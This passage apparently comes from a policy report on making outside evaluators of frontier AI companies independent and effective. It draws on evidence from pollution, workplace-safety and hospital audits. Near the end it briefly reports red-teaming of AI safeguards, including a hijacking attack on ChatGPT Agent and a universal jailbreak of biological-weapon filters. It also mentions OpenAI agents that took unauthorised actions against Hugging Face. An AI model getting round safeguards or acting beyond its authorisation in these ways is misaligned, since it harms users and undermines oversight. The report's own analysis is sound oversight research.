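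What auditors report varies with their training and experience as well as with who pays them. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team had less training or experience, and when one of its members had audited the factory before. The auditors weren't assigned at random, and factories that pay for their own audits may have fewer violations to report. Still, the result for payment agrees with Gujarat's, and the results for training and experience suggest that an independent auditor can miss a great deal if it doesn't know what to look for.

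### Would the same changes work for AI?

Spot checks might work better on AI models than on factories. Wastewater varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest checker can get different readings. A second team of AI evaluators could run the same test on the same saved version of a model and should get nearly the same result, if the company gave it access. The checkers could also plant a known fault in a copy of the model and see whether the evaluators being checked reported it. Planting pollution in a working factory is much harder. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal for this kind of check by the economist David Rahman.

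Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be harder. Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, whereas nobody has agreed how much help with a cyberattack is too much for a model to give. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported widespread questions about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Two honest evaluators could get the same test result and disagree about whether it should stop a release. A bonus for agreeing with the checker would then reward evaluators for guessing the checker's opinion.

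Random assignment is also harder for AI. Gujarat's regulator could draw on at least 34 audit firms in each year of the experiment, but only a few organisations may be able to test a frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons risks. But even a lottery among three evaluators would stop a company from picking the most lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year if it needs a long time to understand its client, and that would suit AI.

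Duflo and colleagues also think auditors may have better reasons to be honest in a concentrated market, where reputations matter more. This is the best argument for letting frontier AI companies hire well-known evaluators. But they add, citing recent American history, that concentration is not enough without oversight. Large credit rating agencies, which securities issuers chose and paid, lost much of their credibility in the 2008 financial crisis.

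The most important difference is that a plant in Gujarat could not legally refuse its assigned auditor, while a frontier AI company usually can unless it has promised in advance to accept any evaluator it is assigned.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators of frontier AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI select the organisations that review them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first "embedded" evaluator, meaning that Faculty's staff work inside Anthropic (Stan, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, 2026). Anthropic is paying Faculty, and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that this is not how evaluation should work.

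METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models can act on their own, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an organisation whose whole purpose is to test unreleased models still needs the companies to keep inviting it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, shows how much that matters. The state funds it, so no AI company can threaten its income. Yet Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI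 or Anthropic, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

Either company may have had an ordinary reason for turning down the tester, such as a tight release schedule, rather than a wish to avoid a difficult examiner. But the refusals show that an evaluator can take no money from a company and still depend on its consent. Frontier AI companies would keep much of their influence over audits if someone else paid the auditors but the companies still chose them.

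Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outsiders more access than before. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome evaluators inside their companies, and OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton responded with conditions that the companies should meet first. An evaluator negotiating alone would struggle to insist on such conditions, because the company can invite a less demanding evaluator instead.

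Letting a government choose the auditor would create a different problem, political influence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's evaluator, a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants its country's companies to win a technology race may also prefer a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence.

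### Who edits the report?

A company that controls publication can influence what the public learns even if it had no say in the evaluator's work. In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two anonymous sources, who were familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals.

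According to Stan's summary of the Reuters story, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, two or three weeks after their public promises. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anonymous accounts of an unfinished negotiation deserve some caution, because companies often begin by asking for more than they expect to get.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

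Anthropic's answer therefore confirms part of the account. It makes some sense for a company to review a new evaluator's draft, because someone who does not understand a model can easily misread a test. But new firms also most need a second contract and are least able to insist on publishing, so a company veto is a bad idea for them in particular. Anthropic could correct mistakes and leave the final decision to the evaluator.

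The word "editing" covers several rights, and some are much more dangerous than others:

| What the company may do | Why it might need to | How it could distort the report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual errors | The evaluator may have misunderstood the model | Very little, if the evaluator has the last word |
| Remove secrets | Rivals or attackers could use them | The secret may be the evidence for a finding |
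| Comment on the wording | The draft may be unclear or unfair | Repeated comments can soften a warning |
| Approve the whole report | A new evaluator may make serious mistakes | The company can delay or block bad news |

Letting companies decide which reports are published can mislead the public even if every published report is true. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports, eight of which describe a serious problem, and companies block four of those eight. The public sees 16 reports, four of which describe a serious problem, so the rate appears to be 25% when it is really 40%. Readers could not correct for this, because they would not know how many reports were missing.

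Removing secrets is easier to defend but harder to police. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model might help a rival copy it and also explain why the model deceives its users. The evaluator would have a good argument for publishing those details, and the company would have a good argument for withholding them.

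In August 2026 the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a report on OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

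The investigators praised the access OpenAI had given them and said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they identified in the report. Identifying the exclusions is a fairly good arrangement, because readers know that cuts exist and roughly where they are. The changes to emphasis and tone may have made the report fairer, but readers who have not seen the first draft cannot tell, and the investigators may want OpenAI to invite them back. Publishing the company's comments beside the report would largely solve this problem with few drawbacks.

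### What would make evaluators more independent?

Brundage and colleagues propose four main safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. And the industry would urgently explore other ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

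Disclosure is the easiest of these and probably the weakest by itself. Everyone in Gujarat knew who paid the auditors. Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, yet the system continued. Disclosure would still be useful in AI, where Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A customer reading a favourable evaluation should at least be able to find out whether the company paid for it and could have blocked it.

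Standard terms would help most with publication. If every contract gave the evaluator the final say over its report and required it to mark each cut, a company could not replace an evaluator that insisted on those terms with one that would accept less. But standard terms can't stop companies from choosing the evaluator that applies them most leniently. Gujarat already had a standard report format and strict rules on qualifications, and plants still found lenient auditors.

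Cooling-off periods address a conflict of interest separate from the audit fee. An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company later may hesitate to embarrass it, especially if the company pays far more than a non-profit organisation can. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that changing auditors regularly is a poor safeguard if the company picks the replacement. Plants there had to change auditors after three years, but they could hire another lenient firm.

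Paying auditors from a common fund comes closest to what worked in the experiment. AI companies could pay into the fund according to their size, and an independent body could use the money to pay evaluators it assigns from an approved list. To check the auditors, Brundage and colleagues also suggest funding independent studies of audit quality and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. The auditor of auditors could repeat a random sample of tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

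The American precedent also shows how hard it is to change who pays. Duflo and colleagues point out that Congress gave the new body power to investigate and fine auditors but left companies to hire and pay them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but even that was not adopted. In every third-party audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The six AI companies that have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 would be following the usual practice.

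### Secrets, scarce skills and distance

AI companies have secrets worth protecting, since a careless report could give a rival years of expensive research or show an attacker how to get around a model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. This protects secrets without letting the company decide what outsiders may know. An independent referee could settle disputes over individual redactions.

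Some precautions against leaks would make evaluators less independent. Reuters reports that one idea under discussion is to have company employees observe embedded evaluators as they work. That might prevent theft, but it could discourage other staff from speaking frankly, and a worried engineer may be an evaluator's best source. Another idea is to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, not just individuals, a small evaluator might have only one client and would lose all its business if that client left.

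Cooling-off periods would also worsen the shortage of people who can do this work. A strict rule could exclude many of those who understand frontier models best, because they learned about them while working for the developers. Short and colleagues' findings on training suggest that replacing these people with independent novices would be a mistake. A sensible compromise might be to let former employees advise on technical questions but not write conclusions about their old employer.

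Even skilled evaluators may not seem neutral to everyone. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people worried about dangerous AI. A body that assigned evaluators would therefore face arguments about who belonged on its list. Teams with mixed views might help, since a finding is more convincing when people who disagree about AI in general all sign it.

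The more serious objection is that an auditor kept at a distance from the company may learn less. In Braithwaite's account, friendly inspectors heard about problems that tougher ones never discovered. METR and Redwood Research could not have read a thousand logs without OpenAI's cooperation. A company that fears an unfamiliar auditor assigned to it might answer only the questions it is asked.

In the Gujarat experiment, however, auditors still visited the plants three times a year, took the same samples and made recommendations, but the plants could no longer hire or dismiss them. An AI evaluator could likewise spend months inside a company and get on well with its engineers while someone else decided its fee and next assignment. Familiarity would remain a risk, since Short and colleagues found that auditors returning to a factory reported fewer violations. Assignments of two or three years,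 with a second team repeating some of the tests, would give evaluators time to understand the company and make it harder for them to overlook its faults.

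## Does it matter what happens after the report?

An independent auditor can write an honest report that changes nothing. The plants in Gujarat probably cut their pollution partly because the reports went to a regulator that could close the plants. A company that accepts recommendations in a consensual audit may face much weaker consequences if it doesn't carry them out. Researchers have studied what can follow a report, including penalties, repeat visits and bad publicity, but mostly in organisations that had little choice about being checked.

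### Penalties in the background

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep a promise to police themselves. Using a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, they tested whether compliance improved at those that had made the promise. Making such a promise is much like accepting an auditor's recommendations, because both are easy to do and may be purely symbolic.

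Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators were closely watching both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Both results make sense if motives matter, even though they seem to conflict. A manager who promises freely may mean it, whereas one who promises under threat may only want to end the regulator's scrutiny. The willing manager may also find it easier to follow through if she can see that her competitors aren't getting away with cheating.

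This is fairly close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, a regulator that starts with persuasion but has penalties available. Customers can play a similar part. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers. Because compliance varied among certified firms, a customer could tell little about a firm's practices from its certificate alone.

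Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. This seriously limits voluntary audits, since those facilities have the most to fix. An auditor should therefore give less weight to a promise from a company that has broken the rules before.

However, regulators did not choose at random which facilities to watch closely. They may watch more closely where local campaigners are also active, and the campaigners might be the reason companies keep their promises. Facilities that promised under threat may already have been in trouble. Short and Toffel's results are therefore good evidence that surveillance and kept promises occur together, but weaker evidence that surveillance causes companies to keep them.

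### Checks without warning

California's safety regulator chooses some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

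The comparison was not fully random, because Levine and colleagues did not know which workplaces had been in the draw and had to pick the comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces they visited. The US Department of Labor's review of the paper therefore rated its causal evidence as "moderate", though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

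The same researchers later studied a proper lottery that OSHA, the federal safety regulator, used between 2001 and 2010 to choose inspection sites among workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, covers 13,251 of these workplaces. Those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries than the rest over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

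The 3% is an underestimate of what an inspection does. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it had drawn, and it later inspected 24% of those it had not drawn. The lottery therefore changed whether OSHA inspected a workplace in only about 56% of cases, and a rough correction gives:

3% / (80% − 24%) ≈ 5%

Arnold Ventures points out that the later inspections make an exact correction difficult. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the effect higher, at 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. It also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the programme looks like good value even at the lower estimate.

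These studies show that inspections reduce injuries, but they don't show how much of the reduction comes from surprise. OSHA's inspectors normally arrive without notice, but they also look at the machinery in person and can impose fines. A regulator could isolate the effect of surprise by announcing a random half of its visits in advance.

American hospitals provide a more direct test of surprise inspections. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes a study by Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and colleagues at Harvard, which covered older Americans with public health insurance at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. The study compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. Because the hospitals did not know the dates, the two groups should have been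 alike, and they were on the characteristics the researchers could measure.

Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for small differences between the patients, Barnett and his colleagues put the reduction at 0.12 percentage points. They had records of 244,787 admissions during visits, which gives:

244,787 × 0.12% ≈ 290 fewer deaths

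The margin of error runs from about 25 to 540. At major teaching hospitals, the risk of death was nearly 6% lower during a visit.

The improvement disappeared soon after the inspectors left. It also had no clear connection with what they had come to check, since the rates of hospital infections, bedsores and cardiac arrests hardly changed. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more alert because someone was watching. If so, the hospitals could save more patients but returned to their usual habits within weeks.

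Barnett and his colleagues compared periods only a few weeks apart, so they could not detect any permanent improvement that hospitals make because they know a visit may come. Research on accreditation over longer periods gives mixed results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) reviewed 24 studies of clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. Some of these studies compared hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them badly, and the better hospitals may have had lower death rates anyway. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in Mexican hospitals may have risen after accreditation, possibly because accredited hospitals took in sicker patients.

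A safety inspection reduces injuries for years, while the benefit of an inspectors' visit to a hospital fades in days. The most likely explanation is that a safety inspector can order a factory to put a guard on a machine, and the guard stays there, whereas hospital staff do not stay as alert after the visit. An auditor of an AI company might therefore do better to recommend that the company's release software block any model that has not passed a test than to recommend that staff take more care over testing.

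### Publicity

In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. OSHA did not tell the public about the cutoffs.

This rule created something close to an experiment, because a factory with $41,000 in penalties is much like one with $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared workplaces near factories on either side of the line. After a press release, other workplaces nearby complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. In the paper's 2017 draft, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 1.7 fewer violations each, a fall of 73%, from about 2.3 to about 0.6.

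Johnson calculated in the published paper that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of a single press release. The draft gave a conservative estimate of 40 or more. The figure evidently depends on how it is calculated, but publicity looks efficient on either estimate, especially as federal and state inspectors reached fewer than 1% of workplaces in 2016. In later slides, *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2022) reported that the effect extended up to 50 kilometres.

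It is much less clear whether publicity changes the company OSHA names. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary for general readers, states that safety improved at the offending site as well as nearby. But in an early draft, Johnson (2014) found that the estimates for named workplaces suggested better compliance and were mostly not statistically significant, probably because OSHA had reinspected too few of those workplaces. Johnson's strong evidence is about other companies that wanted to avoid similar publicity. If an evaluator published damaging findings about one AI company, the clearest effect might be on its competitors.

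Publicity also needs an audience that can act on it. Workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong, whether or not their own staff were unionized. Johnson infers that employers feared what workers would do with the information, such as demanding higher pay for dangerous work. The effect was also larger in areas with healthy local newspapers.

The ICO gave up this kind of pressure when it left the names of the hiring-tool makers out of its report. Employers could not tell from the report which companies had the worst faults and avoid them, and job applicants could not tell which to complain to. AI researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs, so they might have the same influence over a frontier AI company that unions had over the factories Johnson studied. His study can't show whether they would use it.

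### Keeping count of promises

GAO, the congressional watchdog that criticised OSHA's voluntary programme, keeps unusually long records of what happens to its advice. It reports making 1,833 new recommendations in the 2025 financial year, and it cannot force federal agencies to adopt any of them. Yet by January 2026 agencies had carried out 77% of the recommendations it issued five years earlier, according to the congressional news site Legis1.

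GAO follows up on its recommendations for years and names the agencies that fall behind. In August 2026, it reported that NASA had made no progress in the past year on four priority recommendations, including one on the transparency of its Moon programme's costs. NASA had 46 open recommendations in total. Officials can't count on an awkward recommendation being forgotten, because they have to explain each year why it is still open.

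Unlike the ICO's official measure, GAO's figures separate finished work from partly finished work. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that by March 2026 Congress and the agencies had fully addressed 72% and partly addressed 5% of the 2,148 recommendations made since 2011 on wasteful duplication and saving money. Some of these recommendations are recent, so there has been little time to act on them.

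In the ICO's police follow-ups, 55% of accepted urgent recommendations were unfinished, but the police had usually had only six to twelve months, so comparing that figure with GAO's 77% would be unfair to them. Still, the comparison suggests that auditors who stop checking after six months will miss much of what happens, and won't know which unfinished work gets done later and which never does.

GAO's record doesn't show that tracking causes agencies to act. To find out, GAO would have to stop tracking a random set of its recommendations and see whether agencies acted on fewer of them. Agencies also have another reason to cooperate, because GAO works for Congress, which sets their budgets. And GAO decides both what to recommend and whether an agency has done it, so it has the same temptation as any auditor to recommend easy changes.

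Carrying out a recommendation may not fix the problem. After GAO's 2009 report, for example, OSHA issued instructions that still left its voluntary programme open to unsuitable members.

### Enforcing a promise through people inside

The economist Laura Boudreau ran an experiment in a situation close to that of a company that has agreed to do something but not yet done it. Bangladesh had passed a rule that garment factories must set up safety committees of workers and managers. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) describes how Boudreau worked with 29 multinational clothing companies, all members of a buyers' group called the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, to enforce the rule on their suppliers.

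According to Boudreau's 2020 summary of her experiment, the sample contained 84 factories, and the buyers enforced the rule at 41 of them, chosen at random. The other 43 had the same legal duty but no enforcement by the buyers, so any difference between the groups was due to that enforcement.

In *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*, Boudreau finds that enforcement by factories' multinational customers significantly improved compliance with the law. It also improved measures of physical safety and people's awareness of hazards, though Boudreau calls the improvement in safety "small but statistically significant". Enforcement did not reduce wages, employment or productivity. The factories had good reason to take it seriously because it came from their customers.

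Boudreau (2024) found that the benefits for compliance, safety and workers' ability to raise concerns were largest at well-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Perhaps managers there held the required meetings but could not fix the problems workers raised, which would frustrate workers more than having no meetings.

Boudreau's results show that a legal duty on paper left room for improvement, and that pressure from buyers combined with internal committees achieved some of that improvement, as Parker's theory would predict. The results can't show whether the buyers or the committees would have achieved the same thing alone.

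In any such experiment, factories under pressure may exaggerate how well they comply. Boudreau notes in the *Supplement to "Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law"* (2024) that the results would be biased if enforcement made factories less truthful. She designed the experiment with this problem in mind. An AI company's account of its progress after an audit deserves the same suspicion, particularly if the company's next contract depends on it.

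### Do penalties and publicity make companies less open?

Penalties and publicity after a report help, but they may also mean that the auditor learns less. If a tip like those Braithwaite's inspectors received could lead to a fine or bad press, the company's lawyers would probably tell staff to answer only what the auditor asks.

Companies sometimes report their own violations to a regulator that can punish them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) studied US companies that did this and committed to policing themselves, in return for lighter enforcement. Their compliance and environmental performance improved afterwards, so Toffel and Short thought the leniency was justified. American firms have also tended to report more of their own violations after an inspector caught them breaking the rules, apparently to show they wanted to cooperate. In these cases, the threat of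 punishment seems to have made companies more open.

More than 90% of the violations that companies disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-policing policy concerned reporting and record-keeping, and they were very different from the violations that inspectors found. Companies may have confessed to minor paperwork faults and kept quiet about pollution. The earlier version of Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities that promised to police themselves had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution, but found no evidence of this improvement among those with worse records.

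Publicity might encourage employees to speak up even as it makes their managers more guarded. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that regulators increasingly use press releases to promote their whistleblower programmes. An engineer who reads that a regulator acted on a tip about another company may be more willing to give one herself.

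None of these studies measured how much companies hide from an auditor they have invited, so the cost of penalties in lost information is unknown. An invented example shows how large it would have to be to outweigh the benefit. Say that a friendly auditor with no penalties learns of 20 faults at an AI company, which fixes 40% of them. Now say that penalties would make the company fix 80% of the faults the auditor reports. The two approaches fix the same number when:

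20 × 40% = 10 × 80% = 8 faults

If all faults were equally serious, the auditor could lose half of the information and do no worse. But a company would hide the most serious faults first. If the ten faults it concealed included the only one that could cause a disaster, the friendly auditor would have been better.

A sensible way to reduce the conflict would be to penalise companies for hiding a fault or missing a deadline, but not for having the fault. A company that told its auditor about a failed safety test would face no publicity if it dealt with the problem within, say, three months. If it didn't, the auditor would name the company and publish the recommendation it had not carried out. US regulators offered a similar bargain to companies that reported themselves, but nobody has tested it on audits of AI companies.

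In a consensual audit, a private auditor may not be invited back if it publicly reports that the company hasn't finished carrying out a recommendation. The company would therefore need to agree to publication before the audit starts, when it doesn't yet know what the auditor will find.

### The features ranked by evidence

The ranking below orders features by the strength of the evidence that they change what organisations do, not by the size of their effect. The order of neighbouring features is debatable. Public tracking comes last because nobody has compared tracked recommendations with untracked ones, but an auditor still needs some form of tracking to find out whether anything else has worked.

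| Rank | Feature | Does it cause change? | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor, and others spot-check the auditor's work | Yes: a randomised experiment on 473 plants reduced pollution | It tested the changes only as a package |
| 2 | Inspectors with the power to impose penalties check the practice in person | Very probably: a lottery and a matched comparison gave 3–9% fewer injuries | The lottery's main result narrowly missed statistical significance |
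| 3 | An outsider with influence over the company enforces its commitment through people inside | Yes, but the safety gain was small: a randomised experiment on 84 factories | Badly managed factories did not improve |
| 4 | The auditor or regulator publicises serious failures by name | Probably, at other companies: 73% fewer violations nearby | The effect on the named company is unclear |
| 5 | Checks come without warning | Probably, but briefly: slightly fewer hospital deaths during visits | The benefit soon faded |
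| 6 | A regulator closely watches the company and its competitors | Unknown: companies under close watch kept more promises | Regulators choose whom to watch |
| 7 | The auditor publicly tracks each recommendation for years | Unknown: agencies carried out 77% within about five years | No comparison group |

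## Do frontier AI companies act on what outside evaluators find?

Outside tests of frontier AI models often produce findings without recommendations. An evaluator might report that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, for example, and leave the company to decide what to do. Researchers therefore can't count accepted recommendations and have to look for changes in what companies do. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler did this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They found that companies had publicly documented an adequate response to only about one in seven serious findings.

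### What companies announced

The four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They picked out the distinct findings and then narrowed them down:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
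| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |

An adverse finding had to point to something that could be a credible hazard under AI companies' published safety frameworks. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it. Of the 179 significant findings, 25 had such a response and 154, or 86%, did not.

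Relying on the companies' own frameworks was sensible, because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy describes. The drawback is that the study excludes any danger the frameworks omit. Setting the criteria for significant risk in advance made it harder for the researchers to pick the most embarrassing cases, but they still had to judge whether each response was proportionate.

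Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 (19%) had identifiable effects on public policy, and only one of those 40 involved binding action. A company that ignored a published finding therefore had little reason to expect a binding order.

### How many fixes could be missing?

The Belfer Center study claims only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses, so the 86% is not the share of dangers that companies ignored. A company counts as not having responded if it fixed a fault and told nobody, or if it announced the fix without crediting the evaluator.

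The size of this problem is simple to work out. If companies fixed a share x of the 154 findings in ways the study could not count, the share of significant findings they acted on is:

(25 + 154x) / 179

| Share of the 154 fixed without a countable announcement | Share of all 179 acted on |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 75% | 78% |

The 14% figure covers only the 25 findings for which companies announced fixes. If companies had also quietly fixed about 42% of the other 154, they would have acted on most of the findings. But some announced fixes may not have worked. If five of the 25 had failed, the share of findings with working fixes would be 11%.

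Companies certainly fix some faults without announcing it, and their security teams often have a good reason for this, because describing a weakness can help an attacker. However, a company that has fixed a fault also has good news to publicise. The true value of x is probably well above zero, but the public record doesn't show whether it is closer to 10% or 60%.

A finding can also go without a response for innocent reasons. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them. If the safeguards on the public version already block the danger, the company may not need to change anything. Findings from the summer of 2026 had been public for only a few months when the study came out.

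The count omits many of the findings most relevant to consensual audits. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had tested over 30 models and shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. The study therefore understates how often companies act on findings if they fix private ones more readily than published ones, and overstates it if publicity is what pushes them to act.

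The 86% also combines findings that evaluators made with a company's help and findings they made without it, so it can't show whether cooperation makes companies more likely to respond. Suppose 60 of the 179 findings came from cooperative work. The 25 findings that companies responded to could include 20 of those 60 (33%) and five of the other 119 (4%), which would make cooperation look very useful. They could also include five of the 60 (8%) and 20 of the 119 (17%), which would make it look worse than useless.

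It should not be hard to separate evaluations done with a company's involvement from those done without it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, already does this for its own work. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a "Partnership" and its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". If every evaluator did this, anyone could compare how often companies respond to each kind.

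Researchers could estimate the quiet fixes by drawing 30 of the 154 findings at random and asking the original evaluators to repeat their tests on the current models. If 12 of the 30 faults had gone, x would be about 40%, with a margin of error from roughly 25% to 58%. The share of all significant findings that companies had dealt with would then be between about 35% and 64%, still a wide range but much narrower than 14% to 100%. Some faults would have gone only because a new model had replaced the old one, so the researchers would also need dated records from the companies. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that publishes the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), already sends AI companies a survey with six questions on outside testing before release, and it could ask for those dates.

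### Weaknesses fixed after government tests

The clearest cases of change followed tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both evaluators work with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, and the two companies described the results on 12 September 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the user's behalf. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

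OpenAI actually repaired flaws that it apparently had not known about, and outside advice is most likely to work in such cases. The repair was also in OpenAI's interest, since customers would not want a product that strangers could take over. CAISI found the flaws in a version OpenAI had already released, so the finding could not have delayed the launch.

From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of those safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to repair the product, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain its filters, but OpenAI did not say how many led to no change.

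UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the cycle repeated. This was a form of verification, because the people who had found the first weaknesses kept looking for more. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the safeguards that works for many different requests. They also set off so many warnings that an ordinary user trying the same thing would probably have lost their account. The ICO published nothing comparable about the hiring tools.

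Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters the company uses to catch jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that it had patched one group of weaknesses and improved its detection of several others. One attack led it to redesign the whole safeguard instead of just blocking that method. A redesign takes more work than a patch, and a company that only wanted to satisfy its testers could have stopped at the patch. For the most recent attack, Anthropic said only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, so that work was still in progress.

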